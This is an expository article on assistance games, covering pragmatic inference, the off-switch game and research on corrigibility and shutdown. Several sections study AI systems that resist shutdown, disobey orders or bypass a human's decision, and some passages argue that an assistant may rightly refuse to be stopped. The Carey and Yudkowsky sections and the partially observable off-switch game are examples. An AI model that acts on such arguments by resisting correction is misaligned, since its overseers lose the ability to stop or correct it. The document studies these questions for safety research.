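Suppose she wants the wide shape, and the assistant's prior probability for it is b. She puts her block at the side. Someone who wanted the wide shape and worked alone would always do this. Someone who wanted the L could start with either block, so she would do it half the time. By Bayes' rule, the literal assistant's belief in the wide shape becomes

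b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b/(1 + b)

A prior of 0.2 therefore rises only to one third. The assistant still thinks the L is twice as likely, so it completes an L by putting the last block on top. If she puts her own block on top instead, the assistant becomes certain that she wants an L and adds the side block. She gets an L either way, and the same happens at any prior below one third.

The assistant would be no more certain if she were more rational, because the calculation already assumes that she never makes a mistake. A lower β leaves the belief further below 2b/(1 + b). The assistant is unsure because a flawless builder of L shapes would also have put the block at the side half the time.

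Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this an *inference ceiling* and prove a general version. Suppose k actions are equally good for the true goal, and all of them are among the m actions that are equally good for a rival goal. After seeing one of the k, a literal assistant's belief in the true goal cannot exceed

mb / (mb + k(1 − b))

The ceiling is always below 1, but it doesn't always cause a mistake. If a person who wanted the L had nine equally good moves instead of two, the side block would be stronger evidence against the L. A prior of 20% could then rise to 69%, and the literal assistant would build the right shape. The ceiling applies to each action separately, so in a longer task she could add evidence with later moves, but here she has only one.

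### How the pragmatic assistant escapes

The pedagogic human compares her two moves by what R1 will do next. If R1 never slipped, a human who wanted the wide shape would get 0 from either move and have no reason to prefer one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac therefore make H2 treat R1 as Boltzmann-rational, so that it sometimes picks the worse block. With a prior of 0.2 and a β of 1 for the assistant, R1 answers a side block with another side block 34% of the time, and a top block with another top block 12% of the time. These are the human's expected rewards:

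| Her move | If she wants the wide shape | If she wants the L |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

Both moves were equally good for someone working alone, and that tie caused the ceiling. A person who wants the L now has a reason to put her block on top, so R3, which does the same calculation, infers from a side block that she wants the wide shape. If she makes no mistakes, its belief goes to 1 from any prior.

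How much R3 learns still depends on how often the human makes mistakes. With the rewards above, a side block raises R3's belief in the wide shape from 0.2 to 0.31 if the human's own β is 1, to 0.71 if it is 5, and to 0.95 if it is 10. The escape also becomes harder as H2's model of R1 gets more reliable, because her two moves then differ less in value. For R3 to think the wide shape more likely than not, her own β must be above about 2.7 if R1 has a β of 1, and above about 545 if R1 has a β of 10.

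The experiments in the 2026 paper are calculations of this kind, with no human participants. As the human in the model becomes more rational, the literal assistant's belief levels off at the ceiling, while the pragmatic assistant's belief approaches certainty. This holds across a range of priors, even at 0.01.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one pass through the four levels gives an optimal pair of policies in games they call *action-separable*. In these games, no action is a best choice for H2 under two different goals, and after any of her best choices, the pair can still do as well as if the assistant had known the goal from the start. The policies are optimal because her action identifies the goal without reducing how well the pair can do, and no pair can do better than one in which both players know the goal. The result assumes that both players are perfectly rational and share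 a prior over a known list of goals.

The block game meets these conditions. The paperclips game doesn't, because a nearly indifferent human has to give up a little reward to signal. In games outside the class, a few rounds of reasoning may not be enough. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) points out that Fisac and colleagues' method doesn't guarantee every hypothesis its own signal.

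### When the human is not teaching

The assistant's success depends on the human choosing actions that teach it what she wants. When Malik and colleagues simulated humans who did this, the human and assistant cooked the correct recipe out of four more than 90% of the time. They succeeded about 70% of the time when the human acted as if alone, and about 40% of the time when she also made mistakes.

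Milli and Dragan ask which wrong assumption does more damage. Write U(human, assistant) for the reward a pair earns. In any game where both players receive the same reward, they prove that

U(pedagogic, pragmatic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic)

The pragmatic assistant is by definition the best response to a pedagogic human, so replacing it with a literal one cannot improve the outcome. With a literal assistant, the pedagogic human does at least as well as a literal human, because her teaching is meant to improve the outcome. The literal assistant is the best response to a literal human, so replacing it with a pragmatic one cannot help either. Interpreting a pedagogic human literally is therefore never worse than interpreting a literal human as pedagogic. This holds even if the human isn't rational, as long as her teaching does not make the outcome worse.

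The block game fits the ranking. These are the average rewards when people want the wide shape 20% of the time, the assistant knows this, and nobody makes mistakes:

| | Literal assistant | Pragmatic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Literal human | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Pedagogic human | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The literal assistant always builds an L, which is right 80% of the time. The pragmatic assistant does better with teachers, but it builds the wrong shape whenever a literal human who wants an L happens to start at the side.

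The ranking compares two mismatches, so it doesn't show which assistant to build for a mixed population. In this game, the pragmatic assistant earns more on average if over half of the people teach. More generally, for a prior b below one third, the required share is (1 − 3b)/(1 − b), which is 78% at a prior of 0.1 and 14% at 0.3. The choice therefore depends on how many people teach and how unusual their goals are.

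### What people do when asked to teach

Milli and Dragan tested their argument on data from *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016). Sixty people moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colours was either safe or lost the player 2 points, which gave eight possible reward functions. Half of the participants played only for points. The others also knew that another person would watch their route and use it to play on a different grid, and that this person's points would be added to their own bonus.

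The teachers behaved much as the theory predicts. They visited more of the safe colours and often looped back over them, returning to a tile 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the players. A standard IRL algorithm assumes that no demonstrator is trying to teach, but it still learned the rewards better from the teachers than from the players, so an assistant can benefit from teaching even when it doesn't expect any.

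Milli and Dragan gave these routes to a literal and a pragmatic assistant and counted how often each picked the right reward function. The pragmatic assistant did worse than the literal one with the players, as expected. It also did slightly worse with the teachers, though this difference wasn't statistically significant. It had done better with simulated teachers, so the real ones must have departed from its model of teaching.

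Part of the reason was that some teachers acted literally. The pedagogic model fit only 70.0% of them better than the literal model did, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the players. In simulations where 70% of teachers were pedagogic, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, and the literal assistant's hardly changed. But the pragmatic assistant would still have been ahead at 90%, so people must also have differed from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan did not identify.

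The pragmatic assistant did no better when given a more accurate model, in which people mix literal and pedagogic moves. Milli and Dragan show with a small example that a model can predict actions better but infer goals worse. Their example relies on a prior that treats two goals as equally likely when one occurs twice as often in the data. With the correct prior, the model that predicts actions better also infers goals better. The example doesn't explain what went wrong on the grid.

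Other evidence suggests that people teach more readily with words than with demonstrations. In a game studied in *Show or Tell?* (2020), most people asked to teach by demonstration just played for the highest score, and their scores didn't differ significantly from those of people playing alone. Teachers who could use a chat window adapted their language to what the learner could see.

In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) found a clear advantage for interpreting language pragmatically. They had 99 people advise tourists on picking mushrooms by choosing from instructions ("take this one") and descriptions ("spotted ones are good"). An assistant that interpreted the 2,772 messages literally earned an average reward of 0.79 on later choices. Pragmatic assistants that made a fixed assumption about how far ahead the adviser was planning earned 0.83 and 0.91,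 and one that inferred this from the message earned 0.94. Even the pragmatic assistants with the wrong assumption beat the literal one, although the researchers had tuned the rationality coefficient on the same data.

This is consistent with the grid results, because advice to a tourist is always a message, while a route across a grid may not be, so an assistant that expects communication is rarely wrong about advice. People also interpret one another's requests this way. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) uses puzzles in which someone asks for "the red key" when there are several. The paper's assistant combined the request with the speaker's actions, and its choices of how to help correlated at 0.96 with the average judgement of 100 people. The correlations were 0.47 and 0.54 for two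 assistants that interpreted the request literally.

### Influence over the outcome

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan that a pragmatic assistant gives people more influence over what happens, whether or not its model of them is accurate. In the block game with a prior of 0.2, the literal assistant produces an L whatever the human does, so a person who wants the wide shape cannot get it. The pragmatic assistant produces the wide shape if the human starts at the side and an L if she starts on top, so a person who wanted an L and got the wide shape by accident can start on top next time.

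That is a good reason to look beyond average reward in a single round, but the 2026 paper demonstrates the extra influence in only one small game and offers no general theorem for people who don't teach. The influence is useful only if people learn how the assistant interprets their actions. An assistant that responds strongly to every action also responds strongly to mistakes. Milli and Dragan's data cannot test this argument, because their participants never saw what an assistant had learned and had no chance to adjust.

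An experiment could settle much of this by having people play repeated rounds with either a literal or a pragmatic assistant, sometimes with goals that the assistant considers unlikely. The experiment would measure how often people pick the more informative of two moves that would be equally good if they were alone. In the block game, that means how often someone who wants an L starts on top. Literal humans do so 50% of the time, and pedagogic humans always do. At a prior of 0.2, the pragmatic assistant earns more if the rate is above 75%. If the rate starts lower but rises past 75% as people gain experience, the argument from influence is right about this game. If it stays near 50%, the literal assistant is the better choice.

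How people and assistants interpret each other's actions probably depends on the task and on the ways people can communicate. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) showed 34 people videos of robots learning to clean a room and to push a box of medicine, and asked how they would help. Some said they would praise or correct the robot, and others said they would demonstrate the task or give it a map. Some would deliberately leave it alone, which an assistant could easily mistake for a lack of interest. The participants only described what they would do. Malik and colleagues ran a small pilot in which people worked alongside a robot, and found some signs that people do teach it, but describe the study as very preliminary.

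## When an uncertain assistant accepts correction

In the games so far, a person steers the assistant by showing or telling it what she wants. Sometimes she also needs to stop it. Researchers call an AI system *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to resist, even without a survival instinct, if it can work out that it cannot achieve its objective once it is off. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asks whether uncertainty about the objective removes this reason.

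### The off-switch game

Suppose the assistant is thinking of throwing out some old jars from Ana's cupboard. Let U be what this would be worth to her. Ana knows U, while the assistant has only a belief about it. The assistant moves first and has three options.

| Assistant's move | What happens | Value to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Act | It throws out the jars without giving her a chance to stop it | U |
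| Switch off | It does nothing | 0 |
| Wait | It tells her the plan, and she either allows it or switches the assistant off | U if she allows it, 0 if she doesn't |

A rational Ana allows the plan if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Waiting therefore brings her the larger of U and 0, which is never less than either. Since this holds for every possible U, it also holds on average:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

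The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two moves. The difference between them is the smaller of two quantities:

P(U > 0) × (average gain when U > 0) and P(U < 0) × (average loss when U < 0)

If the assistant would otherwise act, waiting avoids the losses Ana would prevent. If it would otherwise switch itself off, waiting adds the gains she would allow. Both quantities are above zero only if the assistant thinks U could be either positive or negative. An assistant that is sure of the sign gains nothing by waiting, so even a slight disadvantage to asking would lead it to decide without her.

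The result also requires Ana's decision to depend on U. If a lightning strike might switch the assistant off at random, staying exposed to it would be worth some fraction of U, which is never more than the larger of U and 0. The assistant has a reason to let Ana control the switch because her decision is evidence about U.

### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose that throwing out the jars is worth +v with probability p and −v otherwise, and that Ana makes the wrong decision with probability e in either case. The two moves are then worth

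acting: pv − (1 − p)v = (2p − 1)v

waiting: p(1 − e)v − (1 − p)ev = (p − e)v

Waiting beats acting only if e is below 1 − p, and it beats switching off only if e is below p. Since 1 − p is the chance that acting would be a mistake, an assistant that is inclined to act should defer only if Ana is less likely to be wrong than it is. With v = 1:

| p | Act | Wait, e = 0.05 | Wait, e = 0.2 | Waiting beats acting if |
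|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.40 | e < 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.70 | e < 0.1 |

If Ana is wrong a fifth of the time, she can stop the assistant that is 60% sure but not the one that is 90% sure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think an assistant is sometimes right not to let itself be stopped. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has fairly good information about what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

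Their own analysis lets U take any value and makes the human Boltzmann-rational, so that she allows the plan with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βU)). The assistant's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. They prove that waiting then beats the better of the other two moves by

σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope is how fast her probability of allowing the plan rises with U, and a correction is a decision that overrules what the assistant would have done alone. The second term is what her corrections would cost if they came at random. The first is the value of the information in them. With μ = 1, the formula gives these values:

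| σ | Act | Wait for a perfect human | Wait for a human with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.21 |

When the standard deviation of the assistant's belief about an action's value is σ = 1, waiting for the fallible human's correction gains 0.18 from the information it carries and loses 0.30 because she may block an action the assistant expects to be good, so the assistant should act. At σ = 2, the gain is 0.56 and the loss is 0.35, so it should wait. If the action's expected value μ is zero, the loss disappears and waiting is best however noisy her corrections are.

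In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the assistant was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence supported. Making it more uncertain than that gave it more reason to wait but reduced the value it produced, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. An assistant that knows almost nothing about Ana's wishes will defer to her, but it will also propose the wrong plans.

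Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped the normal distribution and the Boltzmann formula. They treat a human who errs as a rational player who, with some probability, wants the opposite of what is good for her. This turns the problem into a standard game between rational players, and the solution needs only a few averages. The assistant should act instead of waiting if

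P(good) × P(she stops it, if good) × average gain > P(bad) × P(she stops it, if bad) × average loss

The left side is the benefit Ana would lose by blocking good plans, and the right side is the harm she would avoid by blocking bad ones. When the assistant is 90% sure and Ana is wrong 20% of the time, the left side is 0.18 and the right side is 0.08 if a bad outcome does as much harm as a good one does good, so the assistant acts. If the harm is five times as large, the right side rises to 0.40, and the assistant waits. A confident assistant can therefore have good reason to defer to a less reliable person if its mistakes would be harmful enough.

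### What obedience costs

The off-switch game has a single decision and does not specify where the assistant's belief comes from. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a longer interaction in which a human gives an order at every step. The assistant infers her preferences from all the orders so far and then decides whether to follow the latest one.

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" (Milli et al., 2017) proves that an assistant acting on its average estimate of θ, the parameters of the human's preferences, does at least as well in expectation as one that always obeys. The two do equally well only if the human never gives a wrong order. If Ana orders coffee every morning for months and then asks for tea, an assistant that assumes her tastes are fixed may conclude that she misspoke. If its model of her is correct, she benefits on average. But the gain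 comes entirely from disobedience. As the assistant's estimate approaches the truth, it comes to follow an order only when the order is for the best available action.

Milli and colleagues simulated this with ten possible actions, each described by ten features that the human might care about. The assistant obeyed most orders at first and fewer as it learned. When the human made more errors, the eventual gain was larger but took longer to arrive, because her orders were also worse evidence of what she wanted.

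The gain can turn into a loss if the assistant's model leaves out something the human cares about. Suppose Ana orders decaf in the afternoon because caffeine keeps her awake, but the assistant's model covers only taste and price. If decaf tastes worse and costs more, the model can't explain her order, so the assistant will treat it as a mistake and bring her regular coffee. In the simulations, assistants whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed more than they should have, and the human could have done better with one that just followed orders. Irrelevant extra features did much less harm. They made the assistant more obedient than necessary for a while, but it eventually reached the full gain.

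A wrong estimate of β, which describes how error-prone the human is, matters less, at least for one kind of assistant. If the assistant ignores its prior and uses the θ that makes her orders most probable, a wrong β only rescales its estimate of θ and doesn't change its choices. A fully Bayesian assistant weighs her orders against its prior, so a wrong β can change what it does. The assistant that ignores its prior is also at least as likely as any other in the study to follow her first order.

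Milli and colleagues used this last property to test for missing features. Their assistant obeys the first ten orders unconditionally. For each one, it checks whether an estimate based on that order alone would have led it to choose the ordered action. If the two actions often differ, its model probably lacks a feature, and it keeps obeying. In simulations, the check improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them in the long run when none were. They advise that assistants should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that designers should err on the side of obedience for now.

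### Errors in the prior

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the theorems' guarantees apply only when people need little protection. His argument has four steps.

1. The theorems assume that the assistant's belief about θ is correct, given the evidence. This requires a sound prior and a sound formula for the reward.
2. An off switch is a last resort for when something in the system has gone wrong, and that may be the prior or the formula.
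3. Some errors make carrying on look better than stopping for every θ that the assistant considers possible.
4. An order to stop is only evidence about θ. If no value of θ favours stopping, no order can make the assistant stop.

His example is a game with a safe action, worth 1, and a risky one. The risky action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, and the two values of θ are equally likely. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has put a plus sign where a minus sign should be. The faulty assistant then believes that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, so it prefers that action to the safe one and to shutting down, whatever the human tells it. The fault coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of games, and the loss of 50 in those games lowers the average by 2.5. Since the human can't earn more than 2 in any game, the human loses on average even with the best possible instructions.

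The human does better if the assistant must obey a shutdown command without deciding for itself whether to. She can then order the safe action and shut the assistant down if it disobeys, which gives her an average payoff of 0.9. But Carey shows that this may fail if a faulty assistant can gain by avoiding the situations in which the command applies. Rewarding the assistant for shutting down doesn't reliably help. A large reward makes a sound assistant shut down too. If the reward for shutting down equals the reward the assistant expects to lose, its behaviour depends on trivial advantages and disadvantages.

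Carey also thinks the check by Milli and colleagues is insufficient. An assistant that recorded a good action and a bad one as the same action would predict every order perfectly, pass the check and then carry out the bad action every time. Carey prefers a small shutdown module that overrides everything else and is simple enough for engineers to verify. The rest of the system should have a slight incentive to keep the module, even when the prior or the reward formula is wrong. He thinks the assistance-game framework could probably describe such a system, though he doesn't construct one.

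Carey's examples show that uncertainty about θ isn't enough to make an assistant accept correction, because the assistant can be unsure of θ and still be certain of something false. They don't show how often such errors would occur. Testing might catch a crude mistake like a reversed sign, but a missing feature of the kind Milli and colleagues studied would be much easier to overlook.

### Fully updated deference

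Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raises a related objection about what happens after the assistant has finished learning. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains his argument and includes an exchange between him and Russell.

1. The assistant's prior and its method of interpreting people determine what it will conclude once it has all the evidence worth collecting.
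2. Designers will not get the prior and the method exactly right, so this conclusion will differ from what people want.
3. The assistant gains by deferring only while a person's decision could tell it something, and it can learn the same things by watching people and asking them questions.
4. Once it has nothing useful left to learn, it expects to do better by acting on its conclusion than by deferring.
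5. It can foresee this from the start, so it already counts an early shutdown as a loss.

If all five steps hold, uncertainty gives the assistant no lasting reason to accept correction, and it ends up in the same position as a machine with a fixed objective. The jar example shows the fourth step. When Ana is wrong 5% of the time, an assistant that is 90% sure still waits. At 99%, waiting is worth 0.94 and acting is worth 0.98, so it acts. Ana gains from this if its confidence is justified, but if the confidence comes from a bad prior, she can no longer correct the assistant.

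Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already conceded part of the third step. In their game, the human's decision is the only source of information about U, and they note that other sources might give an assistant reason to learn first and decide about shutdown later. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the absence of other sources as a further condition for deference, alongside well-calibrated uncertainty and a reasonably rational human.

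Russell disputes the second and fifth steps. The example in the 2022 article is an assistant that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips and unsure only about the colour. He replies that this could happen only if the designers had given every other goal a probability of zero, and that an assistant with a broad prior would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. On the fifth step, he points out that "carry on observing" is a plan the assistant can put to a human. Unless it already knows what she will decide, it should ask, by the off-switch theorem. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, he sees no problem with the assistant going ahead. He adds that small errors may not matter much, because an assistant whose final goal gave people 99.9% of what they could have had would probably still serve them far better than their own efforts.

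Yudkowsky answers that an assistant stops learning when more evidence isn't worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects any learning rule that people can state today to end up so far from human values that acting on it would destroy everything they care about. If somebody did find the right rule, he says, the machine would not need correction, which is different from accepting it.

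A defender of assistance games could accept that last point and argue that an assistant which has really learned what people want serves them by refusing a mistaken order to stop. Parents likewise don't obey a toddler who screams at them to go away for ever, and the toddler is better off for it. But this argument depends on the assistant having really learned what people want. If it hasn't, the off switch no longer protects them.

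Russell's appeal to the theorem is the weakest of his replies, since the theorem assumes the assistant's belief is correct and Yudkowsky denies in his second step that it will be. Russell's point about small errors is stronger. Yudkowsky's argument works only if the final error is large as well as permanent, and he asserts this without proving it. Settling the matter requires knowing how much damage a slightly wrong prior or model of the human does after a great deal of evidence. The off-switch game can't show this, because it takes the assistant's belief as given.

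### When each side knows something the other doesn't

Both objections assume a flawed assistant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, shows that even a perfect assistant with a perfectly rational human may do best to avoid letting her decide, if each has information the other lacks. In earlier versions of the game, the human knew everything relevant.

In their example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant writes a program that is equally likely to be legacy code, which suits version 1.0, or modern code, which suits version 2.0. Only the assistant knows which it has written. Running the program has these values, and not running it is worth 0:

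| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human has to judge by her version alone. The program is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so she stops it, and 2 on average on version 2.0, so she allows it. The pair then earn 1 on average. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code immediately and waits only with modern code. The human can then infer from its waiting that the code is modern, and she allows it on version 2.0 and stops it on version 1.0. This earns 1.75 on average, the most they can earn.

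Deference remains optimal if the assistant knows nothing useful that the human doesn't. In between, giving her more information can make the assistant defer less. Garber and colleagues prove this with a variant that has versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0 and two types of code:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of her version number, the best plan is for the assistant always to wait, and the pair earn an average of 1. If she sees the full number, the best plan is for the assistant to run type A immediately and wait only with type B. She can then infer from the wait that the type is B, and allow it on version 1.1 but stop it on 1.0. The average rises to 1.33, but she controls fewer of the decisions.

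Communication has similarly mixed effects. In the first example, the assistant can say in one word which code it has written. The human can then make every decision correctly, and the pair earn 2 with the assistant always waiting. In general, an assistant that can report everything it knows can always defer without loss. But Garber and colleagues prove that when the assistant can't report everything, letting it say slightly more sometimes makes it defer less. The added messages make new joint plans possible, and the best of these may use waiting as an extra signal.

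When the human and the assistant play optimally together, more information and wider communication channels never lower their payoff, so in these games the human benefits whenever the assistant bypasses her. Garber and colleagues are still concerned, because the payoffs in such a model may not capture everything she wants. They also leave open how often games like these arise in practice. Similar effects appear when the human doesn't draw inferences from the assistant's behaviour. Extra information for her can then even lower the payoff, which gives the assistant a reason to influence what she sees.

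### Choices between things that don't compare

All of these models assume that a person can rank any two outcomes. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that this assumption can undermine deference. They begin by rebuilding the off-switch game around an assistant that learns a person's values from her choices. They object that in the version by Wängberg and colleagues the assistant never learns from the human, and that few people err by seeking the worst outcome. Their version confirms the main result that an assistant defers to a fallible person only if it keeps track of its uncertainty. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy choices, an assistant that kept only a single best estimate of the person's values never deferred.

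Suppose Ana judges drinks by taste and by how well she sleeps afterwards. Coffee beats herbal tea by one point on taste and loses by one point on sleep. She judges both correctly but has no fixed way of weighing them against each other. When she chooses, the weight she puts on taste varies around an average of 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and sleep gets the rest. She picks coffee whenever the weight on taste is above 0.5, which happens about 84% of the time. An assistant that assumes a single scale of value will conclude that she prefers coffee and chooses wrongly 16% of the time. In the jar example, an assistant that was 90% sure of its plan would overrule someone with that error rate.

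Benavoli and colleagues prove that a rational person who has to choose between options she can't compare looks error-prone, and that an assistant with no uncertainty of its own will then never defer to her. They point out that RLHF data usually comes from forced choices of this kind. They propose letting people answer that two options are incomparable. The assistant then learns a separate score for each consideration and treats one option as better only if it scores higher on all of them. Under this rule, neither acting nor doing nothing is ever better than deferring to a rational person.

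Even if nothing beats deferring, the rule may not require the assistant to defer, because the assistant may be unable to compare deferring with acting. If the person also makes real mistakes, whether the assistant should defer still depends on the details.

The same paper treats shutdown commands separately. It builds on a 2024 theorem by Elliott Thornley, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates. Under Thornley's conditions, an agent will try to prevent its off button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without the press, and will try to cause the press if it prefers what it expects to happen with it. A designer could add a bonus for complying with the human's instruction, but any finite bonus can be too small. For example, a bonus of 10 outweighs three tasks worth 3 each but not four. An infinite bonus would make the differences between tasks irrelevant,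 leaving the assistant unable to choose among them.

Benavoli and colleagues therefore have the assistant rank outcomes first by how well they comply with the shutdown instruction, and consider the task only to break ties. They recommend building this order in, because it would be hard for an assistant to learn the order from examples of people's choices. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a similar framework by Nayebi (2025) that provably meets criteria for corrigibility without any uncertainty about preferences.

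With such a ranking, the assistant accepts shutdown because the designer has put it first, much as in Carey's proposal for a separate module. Uncertainty then affects only how the assistant does the task. Benavoli and colleagues think this approach works better for shutdown than for a vaguer rule such as "do not kill", which could stop a robot from ever driving a car, since every trip carries some risk of a fatal accident. An order to shut down is clearer, but people still have to make it safe to obey. For example, switching off an aircraft's autopilot is acceptable because a pilot can take over.

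## Models of human error and the cost of a wrong one

Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about how much harm a slightly wrong model of people can do. Any assistant needs a model of people, because a choice is evidence about θ only if the assistant assumes something about how people choose. The usual assumption is Boltzmann rationality, which researchers have extended well beyond simple choices like picking between two drinks.

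### One formula for many kinds of feedback

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of feedback as a choice that roughly maximizes reward. To interpret a choice, the assistant has to know which options the person was choosing from. It also needs a *grounding*, which translates each option into behaviour by the assistant, because a reward function can score behaviour but not a sentence or the press of a button. The probability that a person with reward parameter θ chooses option c is then

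P(c | θ) = exp(β·r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β·r(ψ(c′)))

where ψ(c) is the behaviour that c stands for, r is the total reward of that behaviour under θ, and the sum runs over all the options.

| Feedback | Options | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours on show | The behaviour itself |
| Demonstration | Every way of doing the task | The behaviour itself |
| Physical correction | Every push she could give the robot's arm | The planned motion, bent smoothly to fit the push |
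| Stop command | Press stop, or do nothing | Standing still from now on, or the rest of the plan |
| Instruction | Everything she might have said | A random pick from the behaviours that fit the words |
| Written objective | Every objective she might have written | What the robot would do if it pursued that objective |

Suppose the assistant is carrying a full pot of coffee across Ana's rug when she presses stop. Before the press, it assigned equal probability to the plan being worth 1 more or 1 less than standing still. At β = 2, the press raises the probability that the plan was bad from 50% to 88%. The stop command therefore ends the plan and also gives the assistant information about θ that it can use the next time it carries something over a rug.

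A model of human error is often weakest in its assumptions about which options the person had. In a comparison, the assistant knows the options because it presented them, but with most other feedback it has to guess. If Ana makes instant coffee because the espresso machine is broken, an assistant that thinks the machine works will conclude that she prefers instant. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They also point out that the type of feedback a person chooses is informative. If someone could have nudged a robot's arm but switched the robot off instead, a small correction probably wouldn't have fixed its plan.

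The assistant combines pieces of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate β for each kind of feedback. This assumes that the pieces are independent given θ.

### A written objective as evidence

The last row of the table shows a way to deal with badly written objectives. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She is thinking only of dirt paths and lawns, so her objective doesn't mention lava. A robot that takes the objective literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest route.

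*Inverse reward design* treats the written objective as a clue to the true one. It assumes that a designer is likely to write an objective if it produces good behaviour in the environments she was thinking of:

P(written objective | θ) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the behaviour it produces in training)

The training map has no lava, so the objective she wrote is equally good there whether lava is worth −10, 0 or 10. The robot learns from her objective how she values grass, but it remains uncertain about lava. If it considered the three lava values equally likely before reading the objective, it still does afterward.

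Even knowing this, a robot that maximizes expected reward will drive through the lava just as the literal one does, because the three values average 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot draw a sample of possible rewards from its belief and choose the route that does best in the worst case. In their simulations, this robot entered lava much less often than the literal one. It also did better when the readings of two sensors, which had always matched in training, began to differ, because it went to the target that both sensors detected.

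In a harder test, the robot had no label for lava, only 50 numerical measurements of each square. It still mostly avoided lava when the designer's objective was a direct function of those measurements. Both robots did worse when the objective depended on a classifier that had labels only for grass, dirt and targets. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labeled lava as a target. The cautious robot's inference was harder because it considered only rewards that were weighted sums of the measurements, and the classifier's labels depended on the measurements in a more complicated way.

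Planning for the worst case makes the robot avoid anything unfamiliar, even an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer questions will work better. Their model of the designer is also simple and doesn't account for systematic mistakes. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method to designers who write a separate objective for each environment. The robot treats each objective as a separate observation and combines them. This approach reduced designers' work and gave better results.

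### What β does

Within one kind of feedback, a wrong β does little harm as long as the true β is constant, because it only rescales the inferred reward, as Milli and colleagues found with orders. If Ana's β is 2 and the assistant assumes 1, it infers differences in reward between drinks that are twice their true size, but it still ranks all plans correctly. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this to extend its guarantees to people who are noisier or less noisy than the learner assumes, if the rescaled reward is still one the learner considers possible.

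The scale starts to matter when the assistant has to weigh the reward against a known penalty, such as the 0.1 Ana loses when it interrupts her. The scale matters more when the assistant combines different kinds of feedback, for example when Ana is careful comparing drinks on a screen and careless making them half asleep, but the assistant assumes β = 1 for both.

| What the assistant sees | How often | Ana's β | True gap | Inferred gap |
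|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the screen, she picks coffee over tea | 88% | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| In the kitchen, she makes tea instead of cocoa | 73% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On a scale where cocoa is worth 0, tea is worth 1 to Ana and coffee 1.5, but the assistant estimates that coffee is worth 3. At the shop it can buy tea or an unlabelled tin that is equally likely to hold coffee or cocoa. The tin is worth 0.75 to Ana, so the assistant should buy the tea, but it values the tin at 1.5 and buys that instead. A β that varies from one comparison to the next can cause the same kind of distortion within a single type of feedback.

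### Fitting β to each kind of feedback

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether it helps to measure β. They first give a person a known reward to pursue, collect feedback, and find the β that makes this feedback most probable. The assistant then uses that β to learn an unknown reward. In their simulations on small grids, the assistant calibrated β on four known rewards, with five pieces of feedback on each, and then received five pieces of feedback about the unknown reward.

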